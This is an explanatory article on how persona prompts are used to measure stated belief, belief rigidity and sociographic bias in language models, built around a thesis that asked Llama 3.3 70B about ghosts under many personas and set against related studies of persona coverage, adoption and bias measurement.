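# Using persona prompts to probe belief rigidity and sociographic bias in language models

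## What persona prompts are and what they are used to measure

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a described person or role, such as a devout older woman, a paranormal investigator or Charles Darwin. Researchers use these prompts to see whether a model's answers change with the social traits of the person it plays, and how firmly it holds to the beliefs it states. For example, in the Leiden University master's thesis *If a Medium Can Speak to Ghosts*, Heemskerk (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about ghosts under many personas, changing only a line or two of text each time. With no persona, the model wrote "As a machine, I rely on empirical evidence and scientific inquiry" and put most ghost sightings down to natural causes or human psychology. As a cognitive neuroscientist, it also rejected ghosts, but more rigidly, writing "My stance is grounded in empirical evidence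 and the scientific method." Heemskerk expected a spiritual medium to believe moderately firmly in ghosts, and the answers of mediums and similar personas relied on personal experience.

That text usually sits in the system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer places before the conversation and that applies to every answer in it. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, lists the person's traits there as plain facts, with no backstory, and then gives the survey question. One of Heemskerk's instructions names the persona and adds that the model's "responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". The method works as a probe because this instruction contains no hint of what a neuroscientist or a medium thinks about ghosts, so any link between the role and the belief has to come from the model's training.

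Heemskerk then asked for two whole numbers, each on a seven-point Likert scale (a set of numbered, labeled options, such as those running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"). The model's answer depends partly on a setting called temperature. A model gives each possible next word or digit a score z and picks among them with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At a high temperature, the model picks low-scoring options fairly often. As T approaches zero, the top-scoring option takes all the probability, so the same prompt produces the same answer. Heemskerk set the temperature to 0 for every persona, but not for the baseline, in which the model answered the same questions without a persona. This makes the persona scores easy to reproduce, but the thesis cannot show how much they would vary if the same question were repeated at a higher temperature.

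A stated belief is the answer a model gives when asked what it believes, and the term does not imply that the model has beliefs in the human sense. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, treat the answer to a yes/no question as the stated belief. They ask that question separately after each round of persuasion, because a model's reply can reject an argument even when its yes/no answer has already changed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use "belief" more broadly, as a shorthand for a combination of measurements inside the model and its tendency to defend a claim and reason from it.

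The practice began with simulated survey respondents. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, cite work by Argyle and colleagues and by Aher and colleagues, first circulated in 2022, that used models in place of human subjects in surveys and experiments. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues checked how well models' answers agreed with those of real survey respondents, and Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky used personas to measure stereotypes. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues published a paper that looked for biases in how models reason once they have a persona, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues studied the emotions that models attach to different religions. In 2025, Heemskerk used the persona instructions from Gupta's group and the levels of religiosity from Plaza-del-Arco's, and added a way of scoring belief on two axes.

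### Stance and rigidity

The two axes are a response to a criticism of the literature on ghosts, which tends to sort people into believers and sceptics. "Believer" describes a person's opinion on whether ghosts exist. "Sceptic" should describe how a person handles evidence, but in practice it has come to mean someone who doesn't believe in ghosts. The split therefore leaves out people who believe in ghosts but would change their minds given good evidence, and people who deny that ghosts exist and would never consider the evidence.

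Heemskerk therefore scores the two things separately. Stance (the thesis calls it "ontological stance") is whether a persona affirms or denies the thing in question, from 1 ("Ghosts do not exist") through 4 (uncertain) to 7 ("Ghosts exist"). Self-rated rigidity ("belief rigidity" in the thesis) is the score a persona gives itself, from 1 (strong scepticism) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strong dogmatism). A persona can have any combination of the two scores, and this table illustrates the extreme combinations. Its roles are placed where Heemskerk expected to find them, which is not always where the model put them.

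| | Low rigidity: open to correction | High rigidity: dogmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms ghosts | Paranormal investigator, who believes but wants evidence | Faith healer, for whom spirits belong to a fixed world-view |
| Denies ghosts | Science education reformer, who doubts and asks for proof | Cognitive neuroscientist, who will not entertain another explanation |

Some people hold strong beliefs and also say they are open to contrary evidence, a combination the usual split leaves out. Pehlivanova, Weiler and Greyson (2024), in *Cognitive styles and psi*, surveyed 44 academics who research psi, which includes phenomena such as telepathy and survival after death. These researchers averaged 77 on a 100-point scale of belief in such phenomena, against about 9 for academic sceptics. Yet both groups averaged 4.5 on a questionnaire about willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view, while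 lay believers averaged 4.2. The groups were small convenience samples and the open-mindedness was self-reported, so the academics' scores may partly reflect how academics like to see themselves.

Rigid disbelief is harder to detect through self-ratings. *Are atheists undogmatic?* (Uzarevic, Saroglou and Clobert, 2017) compared Christians, atheists and agnostics among 788 people in Britain, France and Spain. The non-believers rated themselves less dogmatic than the Christians did, but they were less tolerant of contradictory statements and less ready to take up a perspective other than their own. Whether they count as rigid therefore depends on the measure. *An Evaluation of the Belief in Science Scale* makes the related point that some people treat science as a kind of secular faith and dismiss its limits.

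Rigidity also differs from confidence. In two samples of people, *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* reports that more dogmatic participants sought slightly less extra information during a decision task but were no more confident in their decisions. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) express this distinction in a formula for model agents that debate one another. An agent's new belief strength equals its old strength plus λ times the force of the argument, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents open-mindedness. Even an agent that starts with the strongest possible belief can therefore change it a lot if λ is near 1, while no argument changes it if λ is 0. When they told three models to be more open-minded, the models changed their stated beliefs more often after a counter-argument.

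Heemskerk's scales do not keep these concepts separate. The upper steps of the stance scale, from ghosts "probably" existing to "most likely" existing to simply existing, are degrees of confidence. The rigidity scale has a worse problem because its low end uses the word "scepticism", whose double meaning prompted the framework. A model that takes "strong scepticism" to mean firm disbelief will give a committed disbeliever a low rigidity score just because of the wording.

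### Five measurements that go by similar names

Rigidity, stability, robustness and resistance mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, but researchers use them for at least five different measurements. Self-rated rigidity is the quickest to measure, since it takes one question. Robustness is how little a persona's answer varies when the same question is repeated. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) put 30 questions about moral values to 15 models under 100 personas, ten times each, and defined robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation (the typical spread) of the repeated ratings.

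Researchers measure sameness under rewording by keeping the persona and the question but changing how the prompt expresses them. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested 41 personas under 48 combinations of persona wording, question format and temperature. On their multiple-choice tests, changing the question format changed the answers more than changing the temperature did. To measure resistance to counter-argument, Huang and colleagues sent models up to four rounds of persuasion towards a false answer and counted how many initially correct answers the models kept. The remaining measurement uses a model's internal activity instead of its written answers. A simple classifier, called a truth probe, reads that activity and scores whether the model represents a statement as true.

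These five need not agree, and often they don't. For example, a model may assert something fluently but abandon it as soon as someone questions it. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the ghost thesis, to play historical figures. It spoke in character, but its internal representation of what is true hardly changed. Even after they trained the model on examples of each character's speech, it defended the character's outdated beliefs only 14% of the time when a questioner expressed doubt.

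Models' self-ratings predict their behaviour poorly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on tasks such as risk-taking and sycophancy (agreeing with the user). Persona prompts made the models' questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found almost no relation between how models described themselves and how 151 people rated their behaviour. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), persuasion shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs in up to 73% of cases, depending on the technique, whereas changes in models' behaviour were largely independent of the technique.

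Asking a model to report on itself can also change the behaviour being measured. Huang and colleagues found that models gave in to persuasion sooner when they had to report their confidence along the way, the opposite of what the team had expected. So when a persona rates itself 7 for dogmatism, the rating describes how the model characterises that sort of person but poorly predicts what the model will do when someone argues back.

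### Three comparisons for bias

A sociographic trait is a social characteristic written into a persona, such as age, gender, religiosity or media habits. Sociographic bias is a systematic difference in a model's output that is associated with such a trait and is not justified by the task or by data on real people. The definition excludes justified differences because people of different ages and religions hold different beliefs, and a model that gave every persona the same answer would misrepresent them.

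The most common test compares two personas. Zhou and colleagues ask the same question under two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as higher or lower risk tolerance. For each prompt, they compute the log odds of answer A over answer B, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. The effect of the attribute is the difference between the two log odds. This method isolates the attribute, but it does not show whether a difference is a stereotype or a fair reflection of the group.

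Comparing a model's answers with and without a persona shows how far a trait moves them from the model's default. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers? (2025)*, a study of conspiracy belief, first collects agreement scores with no persona and then adds personas that vary by age, sex, race, affluence and political orientation. However, the default does not represent a neutral person. Llama's default answer on ghosts was given as "a machine", and no human group should be expected to match it. Heemskerk, like Guerra-Solano and Li, therefore also included a persona that was just "a human".

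Showing that a model misrepresents a group requires comparing its persona's answers with those of real members of the group. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning (2026)* builds personas from age, gender and ethnicity and compares their answers with those of human annotators from matching groups. This comparison can reverse the conclusions of other tests. Heemskerk found no significant difference in stance between male and female personas, but surveys cited in the thesis show that women are more likely than men to believe in ghosts, so the personas may be missing a real difference. Zhou and colleagues found that choosing the version of a model that responds more strongly to personas could worsen its fit to human survey answers.

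All three comparisons need a measure of size, because with enough answers even a trivial gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would not easily produce it. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Heemskerk's personas scored slightly lower on ghost belief after reading a ghost story, with a d of 0.19, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that group membership accounts for. For religiosity and stance in the thesis, it was 0.325, or about a third. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. Costa and colleagues found an r of −0.03 between a model's robustness and its susceptibility, which is how much its answers differ from one persona to another, so models that give more consistent answers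 when asked again are no harder to sway by changing the persona. Between Heemskerk's two axes, r was 0.35, a moderate link that may well be partly due to the ambiguous word "scepticism".

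## Building personas that cover the range of belief positions

A two-axis belief scale is only useful if personas fall in every part of it. If a study produces only firm believers and mild doubters, the model may be unable to play an open-minded believer, or the researcher may never have asked for one. Heemskerk therefore ran four pilots on Llama 3.3 70B before the main study of ghost belief. One looked for roles that spread across the grid of stance and rigidity, and the other three tested how the model handles a persona's social traits.

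### The seven archetypes

An archetype persona is a recognisable role, such as "faith healer", that suggests a particular belief position. To find such roles, Heemskerk made a three-by-three grid, with disbelief, uncertainty and belief on one side and scepticism, neutrality and dogmatism on the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten personas for each cell, 90 in total. Each had to be a real profession or group whose name did not state a belief. For instance, a materialist philosopher might fill the cell for dogmatic disbelievers.

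Llama then took on each of the 90 roles and rated its belief and its rigidity from 1 to 5. The personas occupied only seven of the 25 possible positions. None had a rigidity of 3, the middle score, even though GPT-4o had written 30 of them for the neutral row. Heemskerk kept one persona for each occupied position, preferring roles that represented a real group well and considering the cell GPT-4o had written them for.

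| Archetype | Expected stance | Expected rigidity |
|---|---|---|
| Paranormal investigator | Affirms ghosts | Low |
| Spiritual medium | Affirms ghosts | Moderate |
| Faith healer | Strongly affirms ghosts | High |
| Urban explorer, who visits abandoned places | Neutral | Neutral |
| Science education reformer | Denies ghosts | Low |
| Forensic linguist | Denies ghosts fairly firmly | Moderate |
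| Cognitive neuroscientist | Strongly denies ghosts | High |

These expectations come from media portrayals, cultural stereotypes and early runs of the framework, and Heemskerk does not claim they are valid. The urban explorer's expected position is odd because it requires neutral rigidity, a score no persona received in the pilot. The absence of neutral scores may be due to the model or to the scale, since the middle score's label, "Neutral / Passive", is a strange way to describe how someone holds a belief. Heemskerk took this absence as a sign that the prompts or the framework needed more work. The main study used seven-point scales, after a trial in which Llama's answers spread over all seven points.

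This procedure is a circular check on the archetypes, because one language model wrote the roles, another rated them, and Heemskerk chose among them by those ratings. The two models learned from similar kinds of text, so where they agree, they may just share a stereotype. The thesis doesn't report how many of the 90 personas were rated in the cell GPT-4o wrote them for, which would at least have measured the agreement. The selection also affects later results. Heemskerk picked these seven because Llama had scored them differently from one another, so unsurprisingly, Llama reasoned in more polarised ways as an archetype than as most other personas in the main study. Choosing the roles with one set of instructions and testing them with another would have been safer.

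All of this matters a lot for coverage, because the 18 empty positions could reflect a limit of Llama, a narrow list from GPT-4o, or the rarity of such beliefs among people. Without any human answers, we can't tell which. It matters much less if the aim is to find out what Llama associates with faith healers, because the association is then what is being studied.

### One trait or four

To find which social trait affects a belief, Heemskerk used fully specified personas, which have one value for every trait in the study. Archetypes cannot show this, because a medium and a neuroscientist differ in many ways at once. The traits in the thesis are age (young, middle-aged or older adult), gender (female, gender-diverse or male), paranormal media consumption (none, occasional or frequent) and religiosity (non-religious, culturally religious, practising or devout), which give 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108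 combinations. The instruction for one of them begins "You are a middle-aged, male, religiously practising, paranormal media non-consumer."

Earlier surveys link all four traits to belief in ghosts. Heemskerk left out another obvious candidate, personal experience of the paranormal, because anyone who calls a strange event paranormal is already inclined to believe in such events.

Using every combination of traits means that each age appears equally often with each level of religiosity, so religiosity cannot account for a difference between ages. But the number of personas grows quickly with each added trait (a fifth trait with three values would raise it from 108 to 324). Rare kinds of people also count as much as common ones, so the average over all the personas does not estimate the average for any real population.

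A single-indicator persona has only one trait or label. The thesis has 23 of these: the 13 trait values, the seven archetypes and three baselines ("human", "average human" and the model with no persona). They are cheaper to run, and they show how the model responds to a trait on its own. But the model might add an unstated age or religion to "frequent paranormal media consumer", and those additions, rather than the trait, might change the score.

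Heemskerk attached the label "Paranormal Media Consumer" to each of the seven archetypes and compared these short personas with 252 longer ones (3 × 3 × 4 × 7) that also had an age, a gender and a level of religiosity. Stance averaged 5.00 for the short personas and 5.72 for the long ones (d ≈ 0.77, p = 0.046). Rigidity was also higher for the long personas, at 4.87 compared with 3.86, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060). Heemskerk concluded that single-indicator personas are no substitute for fully specified ones, and used the short personas mainly to study the model's reasoning.

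The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Each short persona also had an archetype, as Heemskerk acknowledges, so these were not really single-indicator personas. There were only seven, so one persona scoring a point higher would have raised the group's average by 0.14. The significance test also assumed that scores vary equally in both groups, which matters when one group is 36 times larger than the other. Welch's t-test, which drops that assumption, gives a p of roughly 0.15 on the reported averages and spreads, so chance could easily explain the difference.

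The long personas may also score higher because three of the four levels of religiosity are religious, and religious personas in the thesis report more belief in ghosts. As a group, the long personas will therefore tend to score above any persona that the model treats as secular. A better test would ask the model which age, gender and religion it assumes for the short persona, write those into a long one, and compare the two scores. If the scores matched, those assumptions would explain the gap; otherwise, the extra words themselves would be changing the answer.

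### Traits the model fills in

Heemskerk carried out the first half of that test by giving Llama each of the 23 personas and having it choose an age, religiosity, gender and level of media consumption from a list. It mostly chose young, male, non-religious and an occasional consumer of paranormal media. Some archetypes changed these choices. For example, Llama chose a higher religiosity for the spiritual medium and the faith healer, while the three science-minded roles stayed non-religious. Without a persona, Llama wrote "None" for age and gender, although the list did not offer that option.

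These defaults are suggestive, but Heemskerk asked only once for each persona, and the format forced a choice. A model that picks "young adult" from three options has not necessarily used a young adult's perspective when answering questions about ghosts. The order of the options could also have influenced the choices, because "Young Adult" and "Non-Religious" came first in their lists. But "Male" came last, so order alone does not explain the pattern.

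When Heemskerk gave the model a full set of traits and asked whether it was religious, every religious persona was Christian, even though the instruction named no faith. The results for "devoutly religious" personas are therefore results for devout Christians, and they may not hold for traditions with a different idea of ghosts, such as those behind the Chinese Hungry Ghost Festival, in which people make offerings to restless spirits. The model also blurred the levels of religiosity, with some practising personas calling themselves devout.

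In a much larger study, *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in other models. They gave five models 826 sets of answers to a 24-question yes/no personality questionnaire. For each set, the model had to describe the person behind the answers, including their gender, race and religion. The team repeated this ten times, and the share of personas in each group hardly changed between runs.

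| Share of personas (%) | Female | Male | Non-binary | White | Agnostic | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 45 | 29 | 99 | 85 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 89 | 91 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 9 | 3 | 62 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 23 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 78 | 0 | 99 | 37 | 61 |

The personas averaged 28 to 32 years old and mostly lived in large American cities. None was Muslim or Jewish. The two Llama models produced mostly Christian men. This fits the defaults described in the ghost thesis for gender and choice of faith, but not the tendency it describes for models to make personas non-religious.

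Amidei and colleagues then changed the questionnaire answers to give the maximum psychoticism score. The questionnaire measures this trait with items such as whether marriage is old-fashioned and whether one would take dangerous drugs. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly all of these models' personas became LGBTQ+. Llama 3.1 70B's personas instead became 94% men and 80% atheists. The team knows of no research that links psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and warns that the models may be treating these groups as disordered. Given the items, a milder reading is that the models are applying a stereotype that links unconventional opinions with unconventional identities.

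GPT-4o simulated the study's original answers, with no real respondents, using the ages and genders of a group of Spanish students who were 79% female and about 19 years old. The mostly female personas from GPT-3.5 and Claude match that group better than the all-male ones from Llama 3.2 3B. Still, the five models described such different populations from the same answers that they must be adding a good deal that the answers don't contain. This is a reason for caution about GPT-4o's role in the ghost pilot. The archetype labels mention no race or religion, but the pool of roles may well lean towards the Western settings that GPT-4o favours.

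### Whether the traits stick

If the model drops a trait halfway through a conversation, that trait can't explain its later answers. Heemskerk built 25 fully specified personas and tested 15 of them with four plain questions about age, gender, religion and media habits. All 15 gave answers that matched their instructions. Heemskerk then repeated the test after a short first-person ghost story told by a young woman, to check whether the model would slip into the narrator's identity, and all 15 kept their traits.

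This tests recall, which required little more than reading because the instruction was still in the model's context. The main text of the thesis states that the traits are "consistently reflected in the model's belief responses", but the pilot did not ask about beliefs. Even with 15 successes out of 15, the true failure rate could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level.

The retest in *The Personality Trap* has the same weakness. When personas answered the original questionnaire again, most of their scores were close to the originals, but their descriptions often paraphrased the questions. One persona "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", which almost answers an item about keeping in the background on social occasions. The personas reproduced extreme traits less well. Those built from the maximum psychoticism score of 6 averaged 5.5 on the retest when Claude 3.5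 Sonnet played them and 2.75 when Llama 3.2 3B did. Personas meant to cover the extremes of a range of beliefs may therefore drift back towards the middle.

Every young adult in the pilot was 22 years old and every older adult was 62, which hints at how narrow a persona can be.

### Whether more detail brings more variety

Adding detail to personas can make them more alike inside the model, even though it leaves the model less to fill in. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background one step at a time. Each persona answered the same questions about taste and opinion. The team averaged the model's internal activity during those answers to get one point per persona, then measured the distances between the points.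 In Alibaba's Qwen-72B, the average distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the most detailed.

Detailed personas were also worse at predicting behaviour. In a set of marketing tasks, personas with just an age and a gender predicted real responses with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for customer profiles written by experts. The models also failed to preserve disagreements between human groups. The correlation between how much pairs of groups disagreed in real life and how much they disagreed in the simulation was weak or negative, as low as −0.37 for GPT-4o's ratings of websites.

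Marketing is a very different subject from ghosts, and distance inside a model isn't the same as a difference in stated belief. In the thesis, religiosity still strongly affected stance when the prompt included three other traits. A researcher should therefore run both short and long personas and check that adding a trait doesn't shrink the effects of the others.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, offer a way to measure variety against real people. They drew 2,000 random combinations from 26 kinds of trait, from age and country to hobbies, and discarded 856 that were incomplete or contradictory. Eight models played the remaining 1,144 personas and filled in a personality questionnaire with 44 questions. The team treated each set of answers as a point in a space of 44 dimensions and compared the points with those of 2,058 human participants, using three measures:

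- Coverage is the share of the human space that the personas reach. The team draws a sphere around each human, just large enough to include a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours, and counts the spheres that contain at least one persona.
- Uniformity shows whether the personas are spread out or clumped together. It compares the distance from random points to the nearest persona with the distance from one persona to the next. A value near 0.5 means a natural, irregular spread, and a value near 1 means tight clusters.
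- Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. This catches personas that are strung out along a line, which can pass through many spheres without resembling a human population.

No model did well on all three measures. The small model Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, at 0.80, but its complexity was 7.3, compared with 14.4 for people. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, had a perfectly natural spread and a complexity of 22.3. Its coverage was only 0.06, however, meaning that its personas varied a great deal but almost entirely in ways that people don't.

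The study also found a conflict between following assigned traits closely and being realistic. In every model where the rank correlation between personas' assigned traits and their answers was above 0.9, personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by a d of more than 6. Psychologists already call a d of 2 huge. A persona can thus follow its instructions faithfully and still be a caricature, and this may be true of a "devoutly religious" persona that scores near the top of both ghost scales.

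Xiao and colleagues measure coverage against real people's answers because people don't give every possible combination of answers. The ghost pilot compared its personas with a theoretical grid and found that they occupied seven of 25 positions. That would be respectable coverage if real people occupied only ten positions on the same scales, but the personas would miss most of the range if people occupied all 25.

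### Other places to find personas

Researchers can sample personas from a library such as PersonaHub, a very large collection of synthetic personas derived from web text, instead of inventing them. Random sampling avoids selecting roles by their scores, as the ghost pilot did, but it doesn't guarantee variety. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that PersonaHub's personas were closer together in the model's internal representations than personas with just an age and a gender. Adding more personas doesn't help much either. When Xiao and colleagues increased their sample from 50 personas to 1,100, coverage and complexity grew slowly and stayed far below the human level.

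Profiles of real participants are a better starting point. The researcher divides the participants into strata, for example by age and religiosity, and draws a set number from each so that small groups are represented. Each persona then has the traits of a real person, whose own answers are available for comparison. A model given these profiles may still answer unrealistically. When Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of their 2,058 participants, its answers formed separate clusters, while the participants' own answers were evenly spread.

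One profile per person also leaves out how much people change with their surroundings. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, scored posts by 1,667 Reddit users, each of whom had written in three communities. About 74% of the variation in the scores was between posts by the same person. Some of that is surely measurement error, since scores from the team's two methods were barely correlated on any single trait (0.06 on average). Still, a believer may well talk about ghosts differently in a paranormal forum than in a science forum, and a fixed persona can't represent that difference.

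The widest set of roles comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models move away from their usual assistant character. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 human and non-human roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The questions, such as one about people who take credit for others' work, were meant to draw different answers from different characters.

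Unlike Heemskerk, Lu and colleagues checked whether the model had taken on the role before using its answers. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded each answer from 0 to 3:

- 0: the model refuses to answer.
- 1: it says it cannot be the role but offers to help.
- 2: it still calls itself an AI but shows some of the role's attributes.
- 3: it plays the role fully.

The team treated full and partial role-play as separate grades and dropped a role from a grade if it had fewer than ten answers there. Although ten is less than 1% of the answers, Llama 3.3 70B reached this low threshold for only 377 of the 550 possible role-grade pairs. The authors say their list of roles is probably incomplete and their ability to elicit them imperfect. They chose the roles for general variety, so a study of belief would still have to measure where each one falls on its scales.

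### What a sound validation needs

The first requirement is adoption, meaning that the model answers as the persona and not as itself. The ghost scores can't be used to check this for the science-minded archetypes. Llama denies ghosts by default, and a neuroscientist persona should deny them too, so the stance score would be low whether or not the model had taken on the role. Failed adoption is a real risk with professional roles. Lu and colleagues observed that models given roles such as researcher or lawyer typically still described themselves as AI. The answer format in the thesis would hide this because the model gives only two numbers and can't say "as an AI". Asking for a written answer first, and grading it from 0 to 3, would reveal it.

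Models are unreliable graders, however. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, cite a test of role recognition in which the best model was right about 69% of the time and people about 91%. Instead of a grader, they propose a program that counts short sequences of letters in each conversation and tests whether two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Nine models scored between 0.40 and 0.57 on eight customer archetypes, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, described by adjectives and sample phrases, which means the personas sounded much the same.

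The scores rose to between 0.59 and 0.67 for five of those models when the instructions specified behaviour, such as how often to hedge or ask questions. The four Google models barely improved. A belief study can't use this remedy, because if a persona is told how rigid to be, its answers don't show what the model associates with its role. The study can still use the test. If no program or reader can tell a forensic linguist's justification for disbelief from a neuroscientist's, the two personas shouldn't count as separate belief positions.

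Testing whether a model retains a persona's traits takes a harder question than the persona's age. The researcher could spend several turns on another topic, then ask a question whose answer depends on the trait, such as how the persona plans to spend a religious holiday. The belief questions should come at the same point in the conversation, because the trait is supposed to explain those answers.

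To measure coverage, the researcher has to give the personas and a varied sample of people the same scales, then count how many of the people's positions the personas reach. The count should include personas the researcher tried and rejected, so that readers can see how hard it was to fill the empty positions.

The same human answers would show whether each persona's position matches that of the people it represents. A faith healer persona might take on its role, keep its traits and fill a useful corner of the grid while expressing views that few faith healers share. The comparison should include the spread within each group as well as its average, because real people in a group will disagree about ghosts, whereas a persona run at temperature 0 gives one answer per prompt. Heemskerk suggests asking people to place themselves on the two ghost scales, but leaves this to future work.

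## Self-ratings of belief in ghosts

In the part of the main study that used no ghost stories, Heemskerk collected 655 pairs of scores from Llama 3.3 70B: 115 from 23 single-indicator personas and 540 from 108 fully specified ones. Each persona answered once under each of five versions of the persona instruction, including one that begins "Adopt the identity of" and another that begins "Take the role of". Apart from the no-persona baseline, every run used a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), so differences between answers should come from the text of the prompt and not from chance.

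The prompt then asked for the model's "personal ghost beliefs" in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. The model had to fill in its stance first and its rigidity second, and the prompt listed these labels:

| Score | Stance | Rigidity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ghosts do not exist | Strong scepticism |
| 2 | Ghosts most likely do not exist | Moderate scepticism |
| 3 | Ghosts probably do not exist | Light scepticism |
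| 4 | Uncertain; ghosts may or may not exist | Neutral |
| 5 | Ghosts probably exist | Light dogmatism |
| 6 | Ghosts most likely exist | Moderate dogmatism |
| 7 | Ghosts exist | Strong dogmatism |

### The shape of the scores

The single-indicator personas used every point on both scales. Their stance averaged 4.15, close to neutral, but the scores peaked at 1, 4 and 7, with few at 2, 3, 5 and 6. Rigidity averaged 4.57, and the most common score was 3, followed by 7.

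People seem more willing than the personas to say "probably". In YouGov's *Belief in the Supernatural* (2025), a poll of 1,118 American adults, 31% said that ghosts probably exist and 15% that they probably don't. Another 20% said ghosts definitely exist, 22% said they definitely don't, and 12% weren't sure. The comparison is loose, because the poll offered fewer options and the personas don't represent any population. The seven archetypes, which Heemskerk picked for their spread, supplied 35 of the 115 answers, and the thesis warns that other personas might give a different distribution.

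Personas that believed more in ghosts also tended to rate themselves as more rigid. The correlation was 0.354, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.183 to 0.504. A straight line therefore accounts for about an eighth of the variation in rigidity (r² = 0.125). But to Heemskerk, the scatter plot suggested that personas at both ends of the stance scale tended to be more rigid than those in the middle.

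A correlation can be zero despite such a pattern. For example, three imaginary personas might have stances of 1, 4 and 7 and rigidities of 7, 4 and 7. To calculate r, we multiply each persona's distance from the average stance by its distance from the average rigidity, then add the results. The disbeliever contributes −3 × 1, the undecided persona 0 × −2, and the believer 3 × 1. The sum is zero, so r is zero, even though stance determines rigidity exactly. If the disbeliever's rigidity drops from 7 to 6, r rises to 0.33. The thesis's correlation could therefore come from a U-shaped relation in which firm disbelievers rate themselves slightly less rigid than firm believers.

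Heemskerk judged the curve by eye. A simple test would be to correlate rigidity with how far a persona's stance is from the neutral score of 4.

The stance labels would produce some of this curve by themselves because they express degrees of confidence. A persona that chooses 7 over 5 has expressed firmness before it rates its rigidity. Heemskerk suggests the model may have learned the link from texts that express belief and certainty together, and expects other models could show a different relation.

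### Scores by trait

The fully specified personas show which traits affect the scores. Each value in the table is based on 180 answers, or 135 for religiosity, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Trait | Value | Average stance | Average rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Young adult | 5.06 (1.42) | 4.45 (1.49) |
| | Middle-aged adult | 4.99 (1.46) | 4.48 (1.50) |
| | Older adult | 5.32 (1.57) | 5.43 (1.36) |
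| Gender | Female | 5.20 (1.60) | 5.03 (1.47) |
| | Gender-diverse | 5.11 (1.18) | 4.41 (1.47) |
| | Male | 5.07 (1.65) | 4.92 (1.55) |
| Paranormal media | Non-consumer | 4.58 (2.22) | 5.25 (1.79) |
| | Occasional consumer | 4.89 (0.63) | 4.04 (1.20) |
| | Frequent consumer | 5.90 (0.62) | 5.08 (1.19) |
| Religiosity | Non-religious | 3.80 (1.23) | 3.39 (1.20) |
| | Culturally religious | 5.27 (1.02) | 4.60 (1.27) |
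| | Practising | 5.27 (1.39) | 4.96 (1.17) |
| | Devout | 6.16 (1.24) | 6.20 (0.90) |

Heemskerk tested each trait with an analysis of variance, which produces a number called F. F is the variation between the group averages divided by the variation within the groups, after adjusting each for its degrees of freedom. These are the number of groups minus one, and the number of answers minus the number of groups. For three groups and 540 answers they are 2 and 537, and for the four levels of religiosity they are 3 and 536. (The main text of the thesis misprints the larger figures as 357 and 356, but its appendix has them right.)

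| Trait | F for stance | Eta squared | F for rigidity | Eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.45 (p = 0.087) | 0.009 | 26.72 (p < 0.001) | 0.091 |
| Gender | 0.36 (p = 0.701) | 0.001 | 8.87 (p < 0.001) | 0.032 |
| Paranormal media | 44.66 (p < 0.001) | 0.143 | 38.23 (p < 0.001) | 0.125 |
| Religiosity | 85.91 (p < 0.001) | 0.325 | 138.26 (p < 0.001) | 0.436 |

Religiosity has the largest effect on both scales and accounts for 44% of the variation in rigidity. Practising personas rate their belief in ghosts no higher than culturally religious ones do, but rate their rigidity a little higher. Devout personas score much higher on both scales, and none rated its rigidity below 4.

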